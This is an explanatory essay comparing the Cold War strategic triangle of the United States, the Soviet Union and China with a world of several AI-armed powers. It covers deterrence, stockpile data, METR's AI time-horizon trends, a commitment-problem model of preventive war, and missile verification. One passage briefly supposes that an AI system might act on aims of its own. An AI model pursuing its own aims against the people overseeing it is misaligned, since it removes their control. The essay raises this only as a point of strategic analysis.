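# How the Cold War Strategic Triangle Differs from a World of Several AI-Armed Powers

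## What was the Cold War triangle, and why compare AI powers with it?

The strategic triangle was the relationship among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from about 1969 to 1989, when each had to consider how its dealings with one of the others would affect the third. All three had nuclear weapons. They armed against one another and changed partners, but no two of them fought a large war. Some strategists now look to the Cold War for guidance about artificial intelligence, because several countries may eventually have AI systems powerful enough to coerce or disarm a rival. The triangle's usefulness as a guide depends on what prevented a large war among the three, and on whether the same conditions would exist among powers armed with AI.

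### From alliance to triangle

China and the Soviet Union signed a thirty-year alliance treaty in 1950, and nearly 10,000 Soviet technical experts went to China to help it industrialise on the Soviet model. Relations worsened after Stalin died in 1953. The political scientist Lowell Dittmer (2014), in *Japan, China and the American Pivot*, argues that the quarrel was ostensibly about ideology but fundamentally about status. Mao Zedong resented the junior role, and Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, broke a Soviet promise to supply nuclear weapons while he sought better relations with Washington. By 1960 the two governments had split. China built a bomb anyway and tested it in 1964.

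In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in a border river. More clashes followed that summer, and Soviet officials hinted at a strike on China's nuclear sites. The two premiers, Zhou Enlai and Alexei Kosygin, met at Beijing airport in September, and the fighting died down. But by then the Soviet Union had replaced the United States as the enemy China's leaders feared most.

President Richard Nixon wanted to leave Vietnam and worried about the growth of Soviet missile forces. His adviser Henry Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972. Three months later Nixon signed two arms agreements in Moscow, one limiting missile defences and the other freezing the number of missile launchers. Under balance-of-power theory, a state would usually back the weaker side against the stronger. Dittmer saw Nixon's approach as new because he improved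 relations with both.

The United States later tilted towards China. Washington and Beijing opened full diplomatic relations in January 1979, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December pushed them closer together. *The collapsing triangle*, which covers 1969 to 1980, suggests that Soviet anxiety about American policy in the Far East first encouraged Moscow to seek better relations with the West and may later have helped to end them. China and the Soviet Union began regular talks in 1982 and restored normal relations in May 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev met Deng Xiaoping in Beijing. Whiting (1990) observed in *Sino-Soviet Relations and U.S. Policy* that American policymakers had not faced a Sino-Soviet relationship so free of serious conflict since 1960.

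"No major war" means that after 1969 no fight between two of the three powers grew into a war. American and Chinese soldiers had fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, before China had the bomb, and the Soviet-Chinese border clashes of 1969 killed men on both sides.

### Dittmer's definition and his patterns

Writers were already using the phrase "strategic triangle" when Dittmer (1981) defined it in *The Strategic Triangle*. He set two preconditions. Each player must recognise that all three matter strategically, and the relationship between any two must depend on the relationship each has with the third. Three powerful countries therefore do not always form a triangle. The United States, the Soviet Union and China would not have formed one if Washington and Moscow had struck the same bargains whatever Beijing did.

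The definition also assumes that the players are free to change their alignments. Tancredi's *Estados Unidos, China e Rússia* summarises the 1981 theory as requiring that each player see the others as autonomous. In his later restatement, Dittmer specified that the players must be sovereign, not too tightly bound by alliances or dogma, and each important enough that its defection would critically shift the balance. It is harder to argue that China met the last requirement, because its forces could reach little beyond its own borders. Its importance came largely from its position next to one superpower and its openness to an approach from the other.

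Three countries form three pairs. If each pair is either friendly or hostile, there are eight combinations, which reduce to four patterns if we ignore which country is in which position. Dittmer named three of these patterns in a 1981 article.

- In a stable marriage, two players are friends and both are hostile to the third. The Sino-Soviet alliance of the early 1950s, with the United States as the outsider, is the clearest case.
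- In a romantic triangle, one player is on good terms with both of the others, who are on bad terms with each other. The United States held this middle position, called the pivot, from 1972.
- In a ménage à trois, all three pairs are friendly. The Cold War powers came near it for a few weeks in 1989, between the Beijing summit in May and the Chinese government's killing of protesters on 4 June, which soured its relations with Washington.

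The remaining pattern, in which everyone is hostile to everyone, Dittmer added later under the name "unit veto". It fits most of the 1960s.

Dittmer also ranked the roles by how well each serves a player. Pivot is best, followed by partner in a marriage, then one of three friends, and outsider is worst. Three-way friendship is best for the group as a whole, but each player has some reason to leave it for a better role, and Dittmer regards it as typically short-lived.

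Sorting real diplomacy into "friendly" and "hostile" loses a good deal. Tancredi points out that Kissinger's own rule was looser, since it allowed the Soviet Union and China not to be enemies, provided each stood closer to Washington than to the other. Scholars have also disagreed about which pattern applied. In 1981 Dittmer thought that the United States and China had been in a stable marriage since 1978. Ross (1986), in *International Bargaining and Domestic Politics*, replied that the pattern was highly unstable, because seeking such a marriage changes how much each partner depends on the other.

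### Deterrence in four terms

Dittmer's patterns describe who sided with whom but do not explain why the hostile pairs held back from war. The usual explanation is deterrence.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker's expected losses exceed its expected gains. The expected loss is the damage the attacker would suffer multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so a one-in-ten chance of losing a capital city can outweigh the near-certain gain of a border province.

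A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Bombers parked in the open at a known airfield do not provide it, because the enemy can destroy them first and may be tempted to try in a crisis. Missiles on submarines at sea are much harder to find.

Assured destruction is a more demanding standard, which requires a second-strike capability certain to do unacceptable damage to the attacker. The United States and the Soviet Union each had such a capability by around 1970, but China did not.

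Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling did more than anyone to establish the idea. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* traces it to a fear of unwanted wars that start by accident or because one side panics about being hit first. If both sides can retaliate even after an attack, neither needs to rush to strike. By this reasoning, even defences can be dangerous, since a country that could shoot down the other side's retaliation might be willing to strike first. That concern lay behind the 1972 limits on missile defence.

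The same essay warns against oversimplifying the record. Strategists have never agreed on a definition of stability, and it was never the only American aim. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling himself advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should serve to frighten and bargain, with the destruction of targets a side effect. The United States tried both to steady the rivalry and to exploit its dangers, often in the same years, so the peace that followed cannot simply be credited to the pursuit of stability.

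### AI powers, and why the Cold War comes to mind

An AI power is a state, or possibly another organisation, that controls frontier AI and can turn it into military or coercive strength. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. Controlling these models and being able to use them for such purposes don't always go together. A company might own a leading model but have no means of coercing anyone, while a state with a large army might rely on foreign models that it could suddenly lose access to.

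The larger worries concern AGI, which is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the prospect of one country gaining dominance by developing such AI first could set off an intense arms race and raise the risk of war. They add that the superpowers spent decades working out concepts and procedures for managing nuclear danger, and that nothing comparable exists for AI more advanced than humans.

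People compare AI powers with the Cold War mainly because it is the best-studied case of rivals living with a new technology that could destroy them, and it ended without nuclear war. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, argues that nuclear deterrence theory is also the richest body of strategic thought on mutual vulnerability and the control of escalation. The article still calls the analogy imperfect, because it may be hard to tell when a rival has reached superintelligence, private companies lead the work, and an AI system, unlike a warhead, might act on aims of its own.

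Most of this borrowing comes from the American–Soviet rivalry. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes stability as a relation between two nuclear-armed states and considers what "today's technological superpowers, America and China" might learn from it. Rendall and colleagues likewise treat the race as one between Washington and Beijing. There may turn out to be only two powers that matter. If there are more, two-player theory leaves out a great deal. A third country can change sides, and a force large enough to deter one rival may be too small to deter two acting together. The number of possible patterns of relations also grows quickly. If each pair is either friendly or hostile, as in Dittmer's scheme, two players have two possible patterns, three have four, four have eleven and five have thirty-four. A triangle is the smallest arrangement in which these complications appear, and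 the Cold War is the only case in which three rival nuclear powers lived with them for two decades.

### When does a difference matter?

When we argue from a historical case, we reason that if the conditions return, we may expect the outcome to return too. For the Cold War triangle, that outcome was the absence of a major war, along with bargaining that worked well enough to produce arms treaties and end the Sino-Soviet quarrel.

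Most differences between nuclear weapons and AI do not weaken the comparison between the Cold War triangle and a world of several AI powers. A difference undermines the comparison only if the missing condition helped to produce the outcome. For example, warheads need plutonium or enriched uranium, while AI models need chips. That would matter if the scarcity of bomb material had helped to keep the peace, perhaps by limiting the number of nuclear powers, and if chips did not limit the number of AI powers in the same way. In terms of probability, let O be the outcome, C the condition and K the other conditions the two cases share. Losing C weakens the comparison to the extent that P(O | K, not C) is lower than P(O | K, C). If the two probabilities are about equal, C contributed little to the outcome.

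The rule is hard to apply. Peace may have had several causes, each sufficient on its own, in which case losing one changes little. Something new may replace the missing condition. AI may also create dangers that didn't exist in the Cold War, and a list of missing conditions would not include them.

Luck may also explain the absence of a major war. If the risk had been 3 per cent each year, the chance of twenty years without one would still have been 54 per cent, so those two decades are weak evidence that the arrangement was safe. Writing about nuclear deterrence in general, Rendall and colleagues similarly complain that its success so far has led governments to behave as if it could never fail.

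It is also unclear how much the triangle itself contributed. *Managing the Strategic Triangle* (Levin and Pollack, 1984) reports on a 1983 workshop where specialists disagreed considerably over whether the concept was any use to American planners. Rozman, in *Strategic Triangles Reshaping International Relations in East Asia*, argues that two-sided relations prevailed throughout the Cold War, apart from the effect of China's change of sides. If he is right, American–Soviet deterrence may explain most of the peace between the superpowers, and China may matter more for the bargaining. That deterrence would not explain the peace between China and the Soviet Union.

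Five features of the period are the likeliest candidates for having helped, each for a different reason.

- The balance of forces changed slowly, which gave a country that was falling behind time to respond before it grew desperate.
- Rivals could count the weapons that mattered, so they could judge the danger and write treaties about it.
- A small nuclear force could deter a large one, so the weakest player did not have to match the strongest in order to be safe.
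- A government under attack would know who had attacked it, and could aim its threat of retaliation at somebody.
- The players were a fixed set of states, so each knew whom it had to deter and with whom it could make a deal.

These features support one another. An estimate of a rival's forces stays useful for longer if the forces change slowly, and a treaty limiting weapons is more useful if no newcomer can build them outside it. It is uncertain how fully each feature held during the Cold War. Around 1970, American officials feared that they were losing the arms race, even though the missiles in question were large enough for satellites to photograph. Dittmer considers that fear, in retrospect, greatly exaggerated. If a feature was already weak in the Cold War, it can explain only a little of the peace, so its absence among AI powers would weaken the comparison only a little.

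## How fast can the balance of power shift?

From 1969 to 1989 the nuclear balance among the United States, the Soviet Union and China changed slowly enough that a country falling behind had years to respond. It had changed faster in the 1950s, when both superpowers were doubling their stockpiles in less than two years. AI models are improving faster still, but the military strength countries gain from them may change much more slowly.

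Speed matters because of the commitment problem: a rising power cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its future strength. A country that expects its rival to overtake it may prefer to fight while it can still win, and a faster shift makes fighting more tempting.

### Warheads from 1950 to 1989

Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, specialists in nuclear forces, compiled yearly estimates of the world's nuclear stockpiles. The Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reprints their series in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which includes these totals.

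| Year | United States | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 0 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 0 |
| 1970 | 26,662 | 11,643 | 75 |
| 1980 | 24,304 | 30,062 | 280 |
| 1989 | 22,380 | 39,000 | 435 |

If a stockpile grows from A to B warheads in t years, its average doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln(B/A). The totals above give the following doubling times in years.

| Period | United States | Soviet Union | China |
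|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.7 | 1.2 | no weapons |
| 1960–70 | 26 | 3.5 | first test in 1964 |
| 1970–80 | shrinking | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 1980–89 | shrinking | 24 | 14 |

The American nuclear stockpile peaked at 32,040 warheads in 1966 and was 18 per cent smaller in 1989 than in 1969. The Soviet stockpile was less than a tenth the size of the American one in 1960 and did not pass it until 1978, nine years after the Sino-Soviet border clashes that opened the triangle. So the balance of numbers shifted a long way over those two decades, but it did so gradually.

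In 1960 the Soviet Union was six or seven years behind the United States, with about as many warheads as the Americans had had in 1953 or 1954. By 1970 it was between eleven and twelve years behind. It still overtook the United States within the next eight years, because the Americans saw no use for more warheads and had stopped adding to their total.

All these numbers are estimates. Kristensen and Norris (2013) complain in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that excessive secrecy keeps the public from knowing the true totals. The Chinese figures are the least certain. Norris and Kristensen halved their estimate of China's arsenal in 2006 after receiving new information, and later estimates put the stockpile at little more than 200 throughout the 1980s. The Soviet series jumps by almost 6,000 warheads between 1985 and 1986. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998)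 lists 4,277 Soviet warheads as retired but intact in 1986, so a change in what the compilers counted probably explains most of the jump. If so, Soviet growth in the 1980s was slower than the table suggests.

Warhead totals also don't show old weapons being replaced by better ones. The balance in numbers changed slowly, but replacement changed the balance in quality somewhat faster. Kristensen and Norris estimate that the United States has produced more than 66,500 warheads since 1945, over twice the largest number it ever held at once. From 1970 it deployed missiles that each carried three warheads and could aim them at separate targets, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. A planner worried about a first strike had more reason to watch these missiles than the total number of warheads.

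The American nuclear stockpile grew quickly in the 1950s and slowly afterwards. At first, the supply of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) limited its growth. The Truman administration ordered new reactors and enrichment plants after the first Soviet test in 1949, and more during the Korean War. Once those plants were running, the United States could build thousands of bombs, and it already had bombers to carry them. By 1964 it had so much fissile material that President Johnson announced cuts in its production.

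Missiles then became the main constraint. A new missile took years to design and test, and it needed factories to build it and silos or submarines to hold it. The United States began work on its MX missile in the early 1970s and deployed the first in 1986. In the mid-1960s, China began designing its first missile able to reach the whole United States, and it deployed the missile in 1981. Governments also wanted fewer new warheads as their arsenals grew, because the twenty-thousandth added much less to a country's security than the twentieth.

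For the same reason, doubling times are a poor guide to power at either end of the scale. Five more bombs could have doubled the Soviet stockpile of 1950. But those early bombs ended the American monopoly and, within a decade, the safety of American cities. This was among the largest shifts of power of the century, and it took about ten years. American officials discussed preventive war during that time, but no president chose it. So slow change was not necessary for peace between those two countries in that decade, though it may have helped in the years that followed.

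### The pace of AI progress

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they improve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes people. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one-half. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours, and it usually finishes several times faster.

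METR (2026) reported that the longest time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives four months, a figure that better fits the models released since 2023. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and doubling every four months multiplies it by eight. The American nuclear stockpile took five years to grow eightfold from its 1950 level, and the Soviet stockpile took eleven years from its 1960 level.

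The speed of AI progress has repeatedly surprised people who track it professionally. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that a model released in February scored about twelve hours, and that by March the forecast already looked much too cautious. The twelve-hour figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test such a model properly.

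The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without assuming that METR knew exactly how long each task takes a person. Plausible errors in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's newest measurements. According to Newsroom America, these include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

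The computing power used to train frontier AI models has grown at a similar rate. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had increased four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or doubled every five or six months. Much of that growth came from higher spending, which cannot keep rising that fast forever.

AI also differs from warheads because it can help make its own successor. A larger nuclear stockpile did nothing to speed up the next bomb. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

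METR, an outside evaluator, has also examined Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.) METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. The public cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

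That assessment greatly changed at least one set of forecasts. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly moved. Their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, they read METR's findings as implying a speed-up that large.

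Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than lose it. Their separate methods put its arrival between February 2027 and mid-2028. They also estimate a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

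The forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and that assumption may be wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records an Ars Technica report that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model over worries about safety and self-improvement. Still, a government planning its defences has to allow for the forecasters being right, and for another revision of the same size, in either direction, within three months.

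### The American lead over China

If two rivals improve their AI equally fast, the balance of power between them may hardly move, however fast AI advances. Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. Even the longest gap is much shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests, or the nineteen years between the first American and Chinese ones.

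But a short lag can mean a large gap in capability if progress is fast. If time horizons double every T months, the models of a leader who is L months ahead have 2^(L/T) times the time horizon of the follower's. A seven-month lead is a factor of 2 if horizons double every seven months, and about 3.4 if they double every four.

AI self-improvement could widen one country's lead over another. Suppose two countries start seven months apart, and AI then doubles the leader's rate of progress while the follower continues at the old rate. After a year, the leader would have made two years' worth of progress and the follower one, so the gap would have grown to nineteen months, measured at the old pace, even though the follower's models had also improved.

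Theft could shrink the gap just as suddenly. Lifland and colleagues think China would probably be able to steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model weights too. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A thief who copies the weights has the model at once, while no Cold War spy could have delivered a missile force that quickly. But the theft doesn't provide the compute to run the model on the leader's scale.

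### From a better model to a stronger army

Time horizons measure what a model can do on a test, but the balance of military power depends on what armed forces can do with the model. There are good reasons to expect that to change more slowly.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the fullest historical case that new technologies shift power slowly. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, and that being first to invent them mattered less. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook everyone, in Ding's account, because it trained enough ordinary engineers to put new machine tools to work in many factories. *Engines of Power*, an earlier article by Ding and Allan Dafoe, argues that electricity and other general-purpose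 technologies changed military power broadly but late, and did most for countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. If AI follows that pattern, a seven-month lead in models might matter less than a ten-year lead in using them.

Military procurement adds delays. In 2001 the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter, but the first squadron wasn't ready for combat until 2015. Even a brilliant AI design for a missile or submarine would need materials, production lines, testing and crews who trusted it. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which sceptics also raise against forecasts of explosive economic growth. Running AI on a large scale also requires data centres, which take a year or more to build, and chip factories, which take longer.

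METR's own tests point to another limit. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes the difference to training, because developers can improve a model quickly at work that a computer can check, such as code or mathematics, but more slowly at work where success is vague or takes years to appear. Much of strategy is the second kind of work, because a general cannot refight a war to find out which plan works best.

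The argument that deployment takes time is weaker when the weapon is software. A model that finds flaws in computer networks may be usable as soon as its training ends. Better software can also improve the drones, radars and satellites that a country already owns. Procurement is sometimes slow because nobody is in a hurry, and it can speed up in wartime. Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and more than a million in 2024.

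AI might also shorten the delays. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast within five years of AI being able to outperform people at most tasks. If design, testing and factory construction all sped up together, diffusion could take less time than it did in Ding's history, when only people could do the work.

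We should therefore expect the balance to shift unevenly, with cyber operations and intelligence analysis changing in months, and fleets, factories and missile forces in years. The effect on the danger of war depends on how much a rival's chance of winning falls each year, and a simple model describes this relationship.

### How a shift in power can cause a war

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* asks why two sides ever fail to agree on a peaceful settlement. War destroys things that both value, so some peaceful division of whatever they are fighting over should leave each better off than a war would.

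Part of Fearon's answer is that a settlement may depend on a promise that nobody can enforce. A rising country may sincerely promise that its generous terms will last, but its rival knows that it will be able to demand new ones once it is stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that several apparently separate causes of war share this mechanism, and that each involves a large, rapid shift in power that the parties cannot compensate one another for.

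In a simple version, a rising country and a declining one divide something worth 1 in every period, such as the income from a disputed region. The declining country would win a war now with probability p, and the winner would keep all the income permanently. The war would also cost the declining country c in every period, because the damage lasts. Both countries value next period's income at δ times this period's, where δ is between 0 and 1. By the next period, the declining country's chance of winning will have fallen by Δ.

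Fighting now brings an expected p − c in every period. Summed over all periods, with each discounted by δ more than the one before, that is worth

(p − c) / (1 − δ).

Now consider peace. The rival can concede at most everything today, which is worth 1. In later periods it will concede only what is needed to prevent a war, which is the declining country's war value at its new and lower chance of winning. Discounted back to the present, that is worth δ(p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ). The best available peace is therefore worth

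1 + δ(p − Δ − c) / (1 − δ).

The declining country fights if war is worth more than this. Multiplying both amounts by 1 − δ turns the comparison into

p − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p − c) − δΔ,

and collecting terms gives

δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c).

The left side is the declining country's loss from the shift. The right side is the most the rival can do today to make up for that loss, which is limited because the rival can't concede more than everything at stake.

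If p = 0.6, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the right side is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the declining country fights if Δ is greater than 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. If its chance of winning is due to fall from 0.6 to 0.3, the number of periods the fall takes determines whether there is a war. To keep the peace in the first period, the rival must concede p − c + δΔ/(1 − δ) of that period's income.

| Periods taken | Fall in each period | Share the rival must concede at first | Result |
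|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.77 | peace |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.95 | peace |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.04 | war |
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.20 | war |

If the fall is spread over ten periods, the declining country has no reason to fight, because the rival gives it 77 per cent of the income at first and less as the rival grows stronger. If the whole fall comes in one period, the rival would have to hand over more than three times the total income to prevent war. The countries, the stakes and the final balance of power are the same in both cases. When the fall comes in equal steps, the first period is the most dangerous, because the declining country has less to gain from war as its chance of winning falls.

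More frequent talks would not solve the problem, because they barely change how large a fall the declining country can tolerate each year. If the two sides negotiate once a year, the limit is about 0.056 a year. If they renegotiate every month, with the same yearly discounting, the limit is about 0.0044 a month, or 0.053 a year.

A more patient government can tolerate only a smaller fall, because it gives more weight to the future in which it will be weaker. The tolerable fall drops to 0.026 when δ is 0.95 and rises to 0.125 when δ is 0.8.

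With one-year periods, a fall of 0.3 in a country's chance of winning has to take at least six years. That requirement would be easily met if AI reaches armed forces as slowly as the F-35 did, but it would not be met if a year or two of research could deliver the same advantage. The dispute over how fast AI diffuses is therefore also a dispute about war. The numbers that would settle it are unknown, and nobody knows how much a doubling of METR's time horizon would reduce another country's chance of winning.

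### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is nuclear retaliation, which easily raises c from the example's modest 0.1 to more than p. When c is greater than p, the declining country does better to receive nothing than to fight, so no shift in power can make war attractive, however large or sudden. Even a one-in-ten chance of damage worth 10 in every period adds 1 to c, and p can never be more than 1.

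Once the United States and the Soviet Union both had assured destruction, neither could have gained from a preventive war, so the slow growth of their stockpiles probably did little to prevent one. The pace of change is more likely to have mattered between the Soviet Union and China, because China's first warheads were few and hard to deliver. The most dangerous moment of the period came in 1969, when Soviet officials hinted at a strike on China, whose stockpile had grown from one warhead in 1964 to about fifty.

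Whether retaliation will protect AI powers in the same way is disputed. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon expects mutual nuclear vulnerability to survive AGI. Karl Mueller adds in his chapter that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival to gain the power to disarm it might attack anyway. Yet an attack on a nuclear-armed rival would still invite retaliation today, so c would remain high for any open war. It would be much lower for secret sabotage of an AI project, which a government that would never start a nuclear war might well consider.

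The model also assumes that both countries know p, c and Δ. AI powers would have to guess all three, and after the revisions of November 2026 they would have little reason to trust an estimate made even a few months earlier. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the main danger, because states may misjudge one another's strength. If so, a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself leads competitors to cut corners on safety. The commitment problem is another reason to prefer a slow race, even if everyone's estimates are correct. Kreps's argument would be stronger if racing faster made rivals more open, but Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping its competitors.

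Governments can also bargain over the shift itself, whereas the model takes Δ as given. In the worked example, the rising country could prevent war by taking six years to rise instead of five. A small slowdown could greatly benefit both sides if the declining country could verify it.

Finally, the model has only two players. A third can make a preventive war more dangerous by taking advantage of whichever country the fighting has weakened. It can also give the declining country an alternative to war, since a new ally improves that country's chance of winning without fighting. China used that alternative when it turned to Washington. Nearly three years passed between the first border clash and Nixon's arrival in Beijing. Although that was fast for diplomacy, it would be slow compared with the pace of AI development.

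## Can rivals measure each other's strength?

From the early 1960s the United States could count the Soviet Union's long-range missiles fairly accurately, and in the 1970s the two countries signed treaties that relied on such counts. AI powers can see much of their rivals' hardware, but very little of how it is being used. A government that misjudges the balance of power may demand too much from a rival, or arm against a threat that does not exist.

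### How the superpowers counted

The Central Intelligence Agency's Corona satellites photographed Soviet territory and dropped the film in capsules, which aircraft caught as they parachuted down. The first fully successful flight, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs than all 24 flights by the U-2 spy plane, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the agency. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) needed a launch site with roads, fences and a lot of concrete. The site took many months to build and stayed in place, so if cloud covered it on one pass, a satellite could photograph it on another.

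Photographs showed how many launchers there were, but revealed little about how good the missiles were. Each superpower therefore also listened to the other's telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its own engineers during a test flight. American analysts could use these signals to estimate a Soviet missile's thrust and the weight it could carry, while radars in Turkey and elsewhere tracked its path. China, the third member of the triangle, eventually helped the United States with this work. The United States lost its best listening posts in the Iranian revolution of 1979, and Beijing then let it install equipment, run by Chinese technicians, in Xinjiang, within range of the Soviet test sites.

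The two arms control agreements that Nixon signed in Moscow in 1972 came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In both, each side undertook to check the other's compliance by "national technical means", meaning satellites and listening stations. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's means or use deliberate concealment to impede verification. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, also banned encrypting telemetry where that would impede verification.

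The negotiators set limits on what they could count. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried inside its silo, so SALT II counted every missile of a given type as a multiple-warhead missile if any missile of that type had ever released several warheads in a test. In 1972 the Soviet delegation would not say how many land-based missiles its country had, so that year's freeze relied on the American count of 1,618 launchers in service or under construction.

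### The missile gap

Before reconnaissance satellites, American estimates of Soviet missile strength were badly wrong. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies then forecast a rapid missile build-up that never happened. The first three estimates below are from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The last is from *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), a secret estimate that the State Department later published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

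| Date of estimate | Period it refers to | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | as many as 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| October 1963 | all first-generation deployment | 4 launchers at one site |

The forecast of February 1960 was therefore at least 35 times too high. American analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but almost none about production or deployment. In June 1961, the CIA (1961) explained that it had plentiful information about factories and air force units from which to estimate bomber strength, but had to rely on indirect evidence for missiles, such as Soviet military thinking. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, wrote in a draft briefing that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but he gave them because the threat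 was too important to leave out.

Analysts filled gaps in the evidence with assumptions, some of them self-interested. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile race, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. British analysts, using much the same raw intelligence, estimated ICBMs more accurately but judged shorter-range missiles poorly. Nikita Khrushchev made matters worse by boasting in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. According to Bird and Bird's collection, CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact that June.

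Showing that a country has few missiles is much harder than showing that it has many. One photograph of a launch site proves that the site exists, but to rule out a large hidden force, the Americans had to photograph every place where missiles might be. In April 1960 a group of analysts concluded that the only operational Soviet site was the test range, yet the official estimate hardly changed for more than a year. It fell sharply in the summer of 1961, once Corona satellites had photographed enough of the country. By then Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

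The mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union had more missiles fed an arms race, though it did not cause a war. After Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and by 1961 it was actually ahead.

After 1961, American counts of Soviet ICBM launchers were good. In October 1963 analysts put the number in operation at 105 to 120, a range of only 14 per cent. But their forecasts remained poor. They expected 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1969, and the Soviet Union had roughly a thousand by then. Satellites could show what the Soviet Union had built and what it would finish in the next year or two, but not what its leaders would decide to build after that.

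Estimates of China's arsenal were less accurate than estimates of the Soviet one. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had between 150 and 360 warheads and might have more than 800 by 1994. Independent estimates for the early 1990s are less than a third of that projection. China had signed no agreement against concealment and deliberately hid some of its missiles. Its arsenal was also so small that an error of a hundred warheads, trivial in an estimate of the Soviet stockpile, might be half the total.

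China knew less about the superpowers than they knew about each other. It first recovered film from its own reconnaissance satellite in 1975, and in the early 1970s it depended partly on what Henry Kissinger chose to tell it about Soviet deployments. Accurate counting helped the superpowers write treaties, but it therefore cannot explain much of the peace between China and the Soviet Union.

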